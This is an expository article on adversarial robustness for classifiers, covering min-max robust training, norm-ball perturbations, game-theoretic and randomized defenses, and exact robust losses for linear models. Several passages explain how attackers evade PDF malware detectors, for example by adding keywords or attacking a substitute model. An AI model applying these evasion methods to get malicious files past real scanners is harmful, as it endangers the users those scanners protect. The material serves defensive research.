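# Min-max robust optimization against feature-space evasion, and adversarial training as retraining

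## Classifiers, feature vectors and evasion

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters, malware scanners and image-recognition systems are classifiers, and most learn their rule from labeled examples. Some have to work against an opponent, such as a spammer who wants a message to pass the filter or a malware writer who wants the scanner to label a file harmless. An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after the classifier is trained, that causes it to assign the wrong label.

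Robust optimization trains a classifier to minimize its loss, a numerical penalty for error, after the attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. What does this involve in practice, and does it differ from the simpler method of attacking the model, adding the attacks to the training data and training again?

Evasion is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently found an effective way to compute evasions with gradients. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" for an input changed within allowed limits to raise the model's loss or flip its label.

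### From a file to a vector

A learned classifier usually takes a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector. Someone has to choose which numbers to compute from the file or message being classified. If e is that file or message and φ is the program that computes the numbers, the classifier receives x = φ(e). Feature space is the set of all such vectors.

A common way to represent an email or a news story is the "bag of words", a vector with one entry for each word in a vocabulary. An entry is nonzero if its word occurs in the text. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give the example of a standard news collection with a vocabulary of 47,152 words. A typical story in it has fewer than 1,000 words, so nearly every entry in its vector is zero.

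A PDF file offers more choices of features. It consists of objects (pages, scripts, embedded media) that refer to one another and carry keywords such as /OpenAction. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) counts how often each of about 100 keywords appears and caps each count at 100. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies detectors that use other features. One detector, SL2013, records whether each of 6,087 structural paths is present, where a structural path is a chain of references from the root of the file to an object. Another, PDFRate, uses the file's size, author name and creation date, along with the positions and counts of keywords. The same file is therefore a different point in each detector's feature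 space, and two different files can map to the same point if they differ only in something the features leave out.

This step is almost unnecessary for images, because the features are the pixel brightness values, usually divided by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

### Training by average loss

Suppose a toy detector uses only two features, the number of /JavaScript keywords (x₁) and the number of /PageLayout keywords (x₂), the second of which is found mainly in legitimate files. It computes a score

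s(x) = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and calls the file malicious if the score is positive. A file with four /JavaScript and two /PageLayout keywords scores 1.5. The weights 1 and −1 and the offset 0.5 are the parameters of the model, and the letter θ stands for all of them together. A neural network has many more parameters, often millions, because it applies layer after layer of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function after each.

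Training is the search for good values of θ. Write y = +1 for a malicious file and y = −1 for a benign one. The obvious aim would be to make as few mistakes as possible on the training examples, but the number of mistakes changes in jumps, and a jump has no slope for an algorithm to follow. Practitioners therefore minimize a smooth loss instead. A common one is the log-loss, log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))). For a malicious file it is about 0.05 at a score of 3, about 0.69 at a score of 0, and about 3.05 at a score of −3, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. With n training examples and L(θ, x, y) for the loss on one of them, ordinary training tries to minimize the average

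(1/n) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

The standard method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm picks one example at random, or a small batch, computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − α · ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where α is the step size. In the toy detector this has a plain meaning. A malicious file raises the weight of every keyword it contains, in proportion to the count, and a benign file lowers them. The steps shrink as the detector comes to label the file correctly with confidence.

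Bottou and colleagues say the method is popular largely because each step takes the same amount of computation whether the training set has a thousand examples or a billion. They also analyze a version that draws a fresh example at every step instead of using a fixed training set. This matters when the examples come from an attacker who responds to the current model.

### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can easily evade the toy detector by adding two /PageLayout keywords, which moves the file from (4, 2) to (4, 4). The score falls to −0.5 and the label changes to benign, although the script inside the file is as dangerous as before.

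Biggio and colleagues ran the same attack on real detectors, using 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding objects is easy because the format lets a user append a new version to an existing file. They therefore allowed the attack only to increase keyword counts. Against a linear support vector machine, which scores files by a weighted sum like the toy detector, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding one keyword (usually /Linearized) until its count hit the cap, then moved on to the next.

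The attacker's calculation closely resembles the defender's. As Mądry and Kolter explain in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples, while an attack changes the input to raise the loss of a fixed model. An attacker can therefore use gradients against any model that can be trained with them.

In NIST's taxonomy, a poisoning attacker acts during training, by inserting or altering training examples or by tampering with the model itself, so that the finished model is faulty. An evasion attacker changes only the inputs to the finished model. A defender who adds attacked files to the training set *with their correct labels* also changes the training data, but this is not poisoning.

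### Norms and ε-balls

An attacker allowed to change anything could replace the malicious file with a harmless one, and labelling that file harmless would be correct. The defender therefore has to specify the set of allowed changes, called the perturbation set. It usually contains every vector of changes δ whose size, measured by some norm, is at most ε. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries. The l2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The points within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x.

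The toy file is the point (4, 2), with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical, and ε is 1. The l-infinity ball is a square with sides of length 2, centered on the point. The l2 ball is a disc of radius 1, which fits inside the square and touches the middle of each side. The detector's boundary is a diagonal line, and the upper left corner of the square, at (3, 3), lies just across it on the benign side. The disc does not reach the line, and the lowest score in the disc is about 0.09. With the same file and ε, an l-infinity attacker can therefore evade the detector, but an l2 attacker cannot.

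The corner at (3, 3) also requires the attacker to *remove* a /JavaScript keyword, which may break a real PDF. If the attacker may only add keywords, the best point in the square is (4, 3), and the detector still catches it. Attacks on working files face many such restrictions that a ball does not represent. Biggio's group used a third measure, the sum of the absolute changes, because it equals the number of keywords added when the attacker can only add them.

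The difference between square and disc grows with the number of features. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and each image has 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses the customary limits for these images, which are 0.5 in the l2 norm or 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. The l-infinity limit lets every color value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Moving every value by the full 8 steps gives a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Researchers choose these limits so that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, which means that a photograph of a dog altered within them should still show a dog.

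### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the architecture and the trained parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

Hiding the model gives only limited protection. Biggio and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 files, labeled them by querying the target, trained a substitute classifier on those labels and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real target only slightly less often than those of an attacker with perfect knowledge. When an attacker can query the model directly, recent black-box methods typically need fewer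 than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

Real attackers often use even simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. These were made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimization. The usual reason for testing against white-box attackers is that they are the worst case, so a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less.

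### Standard and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered examples held out of training that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict definition that Croce and colleagues give, is the share it labels correctly under every change in the attacker's perturbation set. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, and when that set is one of the usual balls, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run a stated attack, often a form of projected gradient descent (repeated small gradient steps that stay inside the ball), and report the share of examples still classified correctly.

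That figure is an upper bound, because a poor attack can fail on examples that are vulnerable to a better one. In an early case, Biggio's PDF experiments, the neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the support vector machines because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, which left the gradient attack little slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each malicious file toward regions crowded with legitimate ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

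Accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack can differ widely, even in models built for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% after attack. The best ordinary model correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered images.

### Why ordinary training gives no protection

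Average loss depends only on the model's output at the training points. Bottou and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that has memorized its training set and returns an arbitrary label for every other input. It makes no training errors, but the slightest change to a training example may flip the label.

Real models are smoother than that and do well on new test examples, but those examples come from the same source as the training examples, unlike an attacker's inputs. Biggio and colleagues observe that minimizing the average loss hardly constrains the score in regions where legitimate and malicious samples almost never occur. A gradient attack can move an input into such a region. Even perfect knowledge of the source would not fix this, because inputs that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to the average.

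Mądry and Kolter compare adversarial changes to a needle in a haystack. A linear classifier with 3,072 features, each weighted 1 or −1, illustrates why. Moving every feature up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by about 55ε, because the changes mostly cancel. An attacker who chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight can shift the score by 3,072ε. Training on randomly jittered copies of the data would almost never include a change close to that harmful.

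High accuracy on ordinary test data does not show that a classifier can resist evasion. Jerry Li's course notes, *Lecture 9* (2019), report that an attacker can get ordinary networks to misclassify nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 test images within an l-infinity limit of 2/255. Tong and colleagues trained a PDF malware detector called Hidost that separated malicious from benign test files almost perfectly, but an attack that rewrote working files evaded it in 98 of 100 cases.

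If a classifier is vulnerable at points near its training examples, the training objective has to include those points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss in its perturbation set, then minimizes the average of these largest losses.

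## The minimax objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of robust training as

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the altered input x + δ. The label y stays the same because an altered malicious file is still malicious. S is the perturbation set, and the maximum is the highest loss that any δ in S can cause. Each example has its own worst δ, which usually changes when the parameters change. E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from the data distribution. This average of worst-case losses is the model's robust loss, and the defender looks for the θ that minimizes it.

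Nobody can average over the source itself, so training uses the n examples at hand:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σ [ max over δᵢ ∈ S of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Solving the inner maximization problem means attacking a fixed model, and solving the outer minimization problem means training a robust one. If S contains only the zero vector, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

A small example shows how the two kinds of training can lead to different models. Suppose the training set has two files, a malicious one at (4, 2) and a benign one at (1, 3), and the attacker may change each keyword count by up to 1 in either direction. The toy detector with the score x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 has a loss of 0.20 on the malicious file. The worst allowed change moves that file to (3, 3) and raises the loss to 0.97. A second detector does not use /PageLayout keywords and has the score x₁ − 2.5.

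| Score | Average loss, unaltered files | Average loss, worst allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| x₁ − 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Ordinary training would choose the first of these two detectors, and robust training would choose the second. The attacker can shift the first detector's score by 2, one for each keyword count, but the second's by only 1.

### What a small value guarantees

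If the loss on an example is small after the worst allowed change, it is small after every other allowed change. A model whose robust loss is close to zero therefore resists nearly every attack within S, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues chose the objective for this reason, since earlier defenses often dealt only with specific known attacks.

With the log-loss, the robust loss limits the fraction of examples that the attacker can flip. For more than two labels, the usual form of the log-loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct label has more than half of the probability and must be the model's answer. So every example that the attacker can flip has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69. If the robust loss is 0.1, the attacker can flip at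 most about 14% of the examples (0.1/0.69).

This calculation needs the true maximum, which a weak attack can miss. A low average on the training examples also does not ensure a low average on new ones.

The minimax objective gives no guarantee for perturbations outside S. An image classifier with a small robust loss for l-infinity changes of 8/255 may still fail when someone rotates the picture, and a malware author may rewrite a file so that its features move far beyond ε. Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of which images look alike to people.

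A small value may also be impossible to reach. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that a classifier can have zero error under attack only if examples of different classes lie at least 2ε apart. In the two-file example, the squares around the files touch when ε reaches 1.5. The attacker can then move both files to the same point, where any classifier must get one of them wrong.

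Because the choice of ε matters, some researchers instead look for the smallest change that alters the label. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call this the min-radius form and note that it is older than the max-loss form used here. They prefer it for testing because it gives a distance for each example, whereas robust accuracy is a single percentage at one ε. For the malicious toy file and the first detector, that distance is 0.75 in the l-infinity norm.

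### Origins

Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is a much older idea than machine learning. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the paper *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. Wald's statistician must choose a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world. Each rule has a risk, or expected loss, under each possible state. Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) distinguishes rules that minimize some average of these risks, called Bayes solutions, from rules that minimize the largest one, called minimax solutions. A University of St Andrews biography mentions a disagreement over how much Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper, a founding work of game theory.

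The objective for robust classifiers combines Wald's two criteria. It takes the worst-case loss over the attacker's changes to each example, then averages these losses over all examples, so a model can have a low robust loss and still do badly on a few inputs.

Robust optimization, whose standard book is by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski, developed the same idea for planning problems with uncertain data. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, explain it with a linear program, in which a planner minimizes a cost c·x subject to the constraints Ax ≤ b. The numbers in A, b and c usually come from measurements, and if they are slightly off, the plan that looked best may turn out to be expensive or may break a constraint. The planner therefore specifies an "uncertainty set" of possible values and picks the plan with the lowest worst-case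 cost, as a precaution against measurement error rather than an opponent.

In some problems, minimizing the worst-case loss has the same effect as adding a familiar statistical penalty. Shaham and colleagues give the example of fitting a linear regression to the worst version of a data matrix, where the total size of the errors in the matrix is at most γ. This gives the same solution as fitting the original data with γ times the length of the coefficient vector added to the fitting error.

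Research on spam and fraud detection introduced an adversary into the classification problem. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that operators kept rebuilding their classifiers by hand as adversaries learned to defeat them. They treated classification as a game and computed a classifier that is optimal given the adversary's optimal strategy. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a classifier trained in the standard way.

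Ian Goodfellow's group discussed the min-max objective for logistic regression, a linear model, but trained its neural networks on a weighted sum of the loss on the original example and the loss on the altered one. Two other groups then extended the min-max objective to neural networks in November 2015, more than a year before Mądry and colleagues. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) dropped the loss on the original example and minimized the sum of the worst-case losses. Shaham and colleagues wrote down the same objective, with an uncertainty set around each training example.

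The two methods are also similar. Each approximates the loss near an example by a linear function, finds the allowed change that most increases this approximation, and updates the network on the changed example. Shaham's group expected this to double the training time, since each update needs one pass through the network to find the change and another to learn from it. Huang's group also tried altering the output of an intermediate layer instead of the raw input. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones and presented evidence that this solves the inner problem well enough for training.

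### Costs, other goals and shifted distributions

Under the min-max objective, every change in S is free and every change outside it is forbidden. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, use prices instead. Their attacker starts from an ideal input xᵃ, such as the spam message as first written, and pays

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

to send x, where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Suppose that adding a /PageLayout keyword costs 1 and removing a /JavaScript keyword costs 10, because the author has to rewrite the script. To get the toy file past the first detector, the attacker can then pay 2 for two added keywords or 20 for two removed ones. A norm ball treats the two changes as equal. To train against such an attacker, the defender replaces the inner problem with the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · cost(δ), where λ sets the weight of the cost. A large change is then possible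 if it raises the loss enough to pay for itself.

The attacker may also want something other than a high loss for the defender. The min-max objective has the structure of a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender fixes θ and the attacker then picks δ. The objective is also zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. Stackelberg games don't have to be zero-sum. For example, a spammer wants spam to arrive but gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate email. The losses in the table above include the worst change to the benign file, though few malware authors would make that attack.

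In the general game, the attacker chooses the change δ* in S that maximizes its own goal u, and the defender minimizes the average of L(θ, x + δ*, y). Brückner and Scheffer studied evasion as a Stackelberg game in 2011. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) object that this method places strong restrictions on the loss and on the attacker's costs, and that it does not suit binary features. In the zero-sum version, the defender does not need to know u. Since δ* lies in S, the loss it causes cannot exceed the maximum over S, so a small robust loss protects against an attacker with any goal. The drawback is that the defender also prepares for attacks that nobody would want to carry out.

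Distributionally robust optimization limits how far the attacker can shift the data as a whole. A common measure of the shift is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into another. With 100 files and an average limit of 0.1, the attacker could move ten files by 1 each or a single file by 10. A limit on each example prevents this, because the attacker can't use distance left over from one file on another.

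Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) that limiting how far each example can be perturbed is a special case of distributional robustness. They set the cost of moving an example to zero within a distance of ε, and to infinity if the example moves farther or its label changes. Any finite budget then allows the same attacks as the original perturbation set.

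### Who moves first

In the min-max objective the attacker sees the finished model before choosing δ. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to commit to a way of altering every example, and the defender would train on the altered data. The attacker can never do better in the reversed order:

max over attacks of min over θ ≤ min over θ of max over attacks.

Meunier and colleagues show how large the difference can be with a one-dimensional example. Half of the data points are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender has only two classifiers, f₁, which labels everything below −0.5 positive, and f₂, which labels everything above 0.5 positive.

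If the defender commits to f₁, the attacker moves the negative examples to −1 and the positive ones to 0, and f₁ gets everything wrong. The mirror-image attack makes f₂ get everything wrong too. If the attacker commits first and moves the negative examples to 1, the defender picks f₁ and labels all of them correctly, so the error is only 1/2, compared with 1 when the defender commits first.

The defender can instead toss a coin to choose between f₁ and f₂ for each input. The attacker still knows both classifiers but has to move each negative example left or right before the coin lands, so half of these attacks fail. Both classifiers still mislabel the positive examples, which are moved to 0, so the total error is 3/4. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose between left and right, the error is 3/4 whoever moves first, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.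 This pair of random strategies is called a mixed Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium without randomness is called pure.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) found in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that whether the real game has a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes, depends on whether the attacker is penalized for altering inputs. Without a penalty, a trivial pure equilibrium can exist. For instance, when the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker pushes every point toward the boundary, and the best boundary stays where it was.

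The equilibrium disappears once the attacker incurs even a small penalty for each point moved or for the distance it travels. The attacker then moves only the points near enough to the boundary to cross it, so the strip on each side of the boundary no longer contains points of its original class. The defender's best response is to relabel those strips. This creates new boundaries, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

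Pinot and colleagues conclude from this that the inequality above is always strict in their game, so an attack designed to work against any classifier does less damage than one designed for a particular classifier. They also conclude that adversarial training has no equilibrium, because once a model has adapted to one attack, a different attack is always the best one against it.

### Randomized classifiers

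Pinot and colleagues also proved that, against an attacker subject to such a penalty, a random mixture of two classifiers can beat any single deterministic one. They trained one network with standard adversarial training and a second on the examples that fool the first. At test time they used the second network with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly under an attack designed for it, compared with 42% for standard adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%.

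The 55% figure may be too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that randomized ensembles built with existing methods are more vulnerable than researchers first claimed. The best attack on a mixture is also hard to find.

Meunier and colleagues showed that the order of play stops mattering when both players can randomize. Under mild conditions on the loss, including that it has an upper limit, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and strategies arbitrarily close to a mixed equilibrium exist. Randomizing helps only an attacker who has to move first, because one who already knows the defender's mixture can do just as well with a fixed change to each example.

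Whether the *defender* needs randomness is less clear, and theoretical results seemed to conflict. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and their coauthors explain the benefit with matching pennies, a game in which the second player wins if the two coins match. A player whose coin the other can see will lose, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the time. A classifier gains in the same way on an example where the attacker can fool each member of a mixture separately but cannot fool all of them with one change. They define the gap on an example as the share of the mixture that the attacker can fool one member at a time, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. They then prove that

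error of the mixture under attack = average error of its members under attack − average gap.

In Meunier's example, each member has an error of 1. The gap is 1/2 on the negative examples and 0 on the positive ones, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture has an error of 3/4.

A deterministic classifier can do even better there. If the defender labels an input positive only when f₁ and f₂ both do, every input gets a negative label and the error is 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two labels, every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well under attack. The counterpart answers "positive" when the randomized classifier's probability of doing so exceeds a suitable threshold. However, it may fall outside the family of models that the randomized classifier mixes. In another of their examples, the best linear classifier has an error of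 1/3 under attack, while an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has an error of 1/4. Randomness can therefore help a defender who is restricted to one family, such as linear classifiers or networks of a fixed size.

Randomization can help the defender more when there are more than two labels. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions for which randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable error, even when the defender may use any classifier.

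All these results measure the average error on a single attempt, but a malware author who can send the same file repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 99.9% of the time.

### Should both sides use the same loss?

The defender wants to minimize the number of wrong labels, but training replaces that number with a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never lower than the error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Lowering cross-entropy toward zero therefore forces the error toward zero too, but an attacker can raise cross-entropy without causing an error.

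Their example is a linear classifier with three labels, whose scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The model chooses the label with the highest score and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The input is (0, −1), the first label is correct, and the attacker can change the input by at most 0.8 in l2 norm.

| Change | Scores | Cross-entropy | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
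| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | First (correct) |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | First (correct) |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Third (wrong) |

The change with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the correct label's score as far as possible but still leaves that label ranked first. The change (0.57, 0.57) lowers the score less but raises another label's score above it. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first change and conclude that the example is safe.

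More labels make the conflict worse. If a model with ten labels gives the correct one a probability of 11% and every other label slightly less, its answer is right but the cross-entropy is about 2.2. If it gives the correct label 49% and another label 51%, its answer is wrong but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. With two labels there is no conflict, because the loss rises only when probability shifts from the correct label to the other one.

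Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a separate goal, in an attack they call BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each wrong label j, the attacker looks for the change that maximizes the margin, which is the score of label j minus the score of the correct label. It then keeps the change with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the change causes an error; otherwise no allowed change does, provided the attacker has found the true maximum. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the input the attacker chose. Because the two sides optimize different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum.

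Huang and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2015, with an attacker who aims for misclassification and a defender who trains on a surrogate loss. In their tests on handwritten digits, this attack was consistently but only slightly stronger than one based on the loss. With k labels, it also took k times as much computation, so they used the loss-based attack for training.

Robey's group tested BETA training on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit and a small standard network, ResNet-18. They compared it with training on ten-step attacks that apply PGD, the projected gradient method, to cross-entropy. The figures below are percentages of test images labeled correctly. The last two columns use APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. "Best" is the saved model that did best on held-out data, and "last" is the model at the end of training.

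| Training attack | Unaltered, best | Under APGD, best | Under APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With the same number of steps, the best models are about equally robust. BETA's clearer advantage is that it largely avoids robust overfitting, a common problem in which models lose robustness late in training. But each BETA step requires a separate calculation for each of the nine wrong labels, which makes training considerably slower.

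BETA is also useful for testing trained models. On nine leading models from the RobustBench ranking, its estimates of robust accuracy came within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster. APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets wrong labels one at a time, matched or very slightly outperformed BETA on all nine. Most of the benefit for testing seems to come from targeting each label separately, which testers can do without changing the training objective.

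Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of trained models. If the highest cross-entropy over S is below 0.69, no change in S can cause an error, however many labels there are. In the three-label example the highest value is 0.97, which is above this threshold, so the objective gives no false assurance. Their criticism matters most when the robust loss stays high, as it does on CIFAR-10, where attackers still fool these networks on more than half of the images. A high cross-entropy is then a poor guide to which examples the attacker can make the network misclassify, and training may focus on changes that cause no errors.

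The zero-sum form also simplifies the outer problem. When both sides use the same loss, the defender can, under mild conditions, find the worst input, hold it fixed and take the gradient there. If the losses differ, the gradient must also account for how a change in θ shifts the attacker's choice, since that shift affects the defender's loss. For a linear classifier with two labels, the choice between the two games makes no difference because the same change to the input maximizes both the loss and the margin, and a short formula gives that change exactly.

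## Linear classifiers, where the worst case can be computed exactly

A linear classifier with two labels scores an input by a weighted sum, s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature and b is an offset. If y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the label is correct and grows with the model's confidence. (BETA's margin has the opposite sign, because it measures the attacker's success.)

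### The worst change, feature by feature

A change δ alters the margin by

y(w·δ) = y·w₁·δ₁ + y·w₂·δ₂ + … + y·w_d·δ_d.

Each term involves only one feature, and the l-infinity ball limits each feature separately, to a change between −ε and ε. The attacker can therefore minimize the terms one at a time. The lowest possible value of term j is −ε|w_j|, which the attacker reaches by moving feature j the full distance against its weight. For all features together, the worst change is

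δ = −yε · sign(w),

and it lowers the margin by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The sum in brackets is the l1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁. It appears because the attacker moves every feature by ε, and each move counts in proportion to the size of that feature's weight, whatever its sign.

The formula does not contain x, so every point in a class gets the same shift toward the decision boundary, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) note in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

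Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). It is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises by one for each unit that the margin falls below 1. Lowering the margin never lowers this loss, so the change that minimizes the margin also maximizes the loss. The robust hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁).

The log-loss works the same way and becomes log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

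A classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5), with label y = +1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a hinge loss of zero. With ε = 0.3, the attacker lowers the first feature, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The worst input is (0.7, 0.8), with a margin of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 and a hinge loss of 0.4. The formula gives the same margin without constructing the input, since ‖w‖₁ = 3 and 1.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.6. At ε = 0.5 the worst input is (0.5, 1), which is on the boundary, and any larger ε lets the attacker flip the predicted label.

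### Other balls and the dual norm

For a ball in any other norm, the largest drop in the margin is ε times the dual norm of the weights,

‖w‖* = the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the distance to the boundary, which solves the min-radius problem. The table applies this rule to the same input.

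| Perturbation ball | Dual norm of w | Worst input at ε = 0.3 | Margin there | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 3 | (0.70, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| l2 | 2.24 | (0.73, 0.63) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| l1 | 2 | (0.70, 0.50) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

An l2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight. An l1 attacker, whose total change is limited, applies all of it to the feature with the largest weight. Biggio's attack on a linear PDF detector worked the same way.

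The l-infinity attacker gains most from extra features, as in the earlier example with 3,072 of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested this attack on a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The model mislabeled 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% after the worst change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the model is linear, its errors can't come from the extreme nonlinearity that many researchers had blamed for adversarial examples in deep networks.

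### One minimization instead of two problems

Putting the formula into the training objective removes the attacker from it:

min over w, b of (1/n) · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖₁).

This function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. An algorithm that finds a minimum has therefore solved the robust training problem exactly for the training set. Neural networks normally offer no such guarantee.

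For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow's group proposed for neural networks, finds the exact worst case in a single step. It moves every feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) observe in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that the many steps of PGD therefore add nothing.

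They also found that standard gradient training solves the outer problem slowly. Because the l1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero, the guaranteed error after k steps shrinks only like 1/√k. They replace the norm term with an extra variable t, constrained to be at least as large as that term. The function to minimize is then smooth, and the error shrinks like 1/k, or 1/k² with an accelerated method. For regression they built a different solver, which took under five minutes to fit a model predicting traits of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. A general-purpose convex solver had not finished the same problem after a day.

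*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies plain gradient descent on the robust log-loss when some linear classifier can label all the training examples correctly under attack. For any constant step size, the weights eventually point in the direction that maximizes the smallest margin under attack. But for any ε and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum after that many steps. During training, the loss also goes up infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

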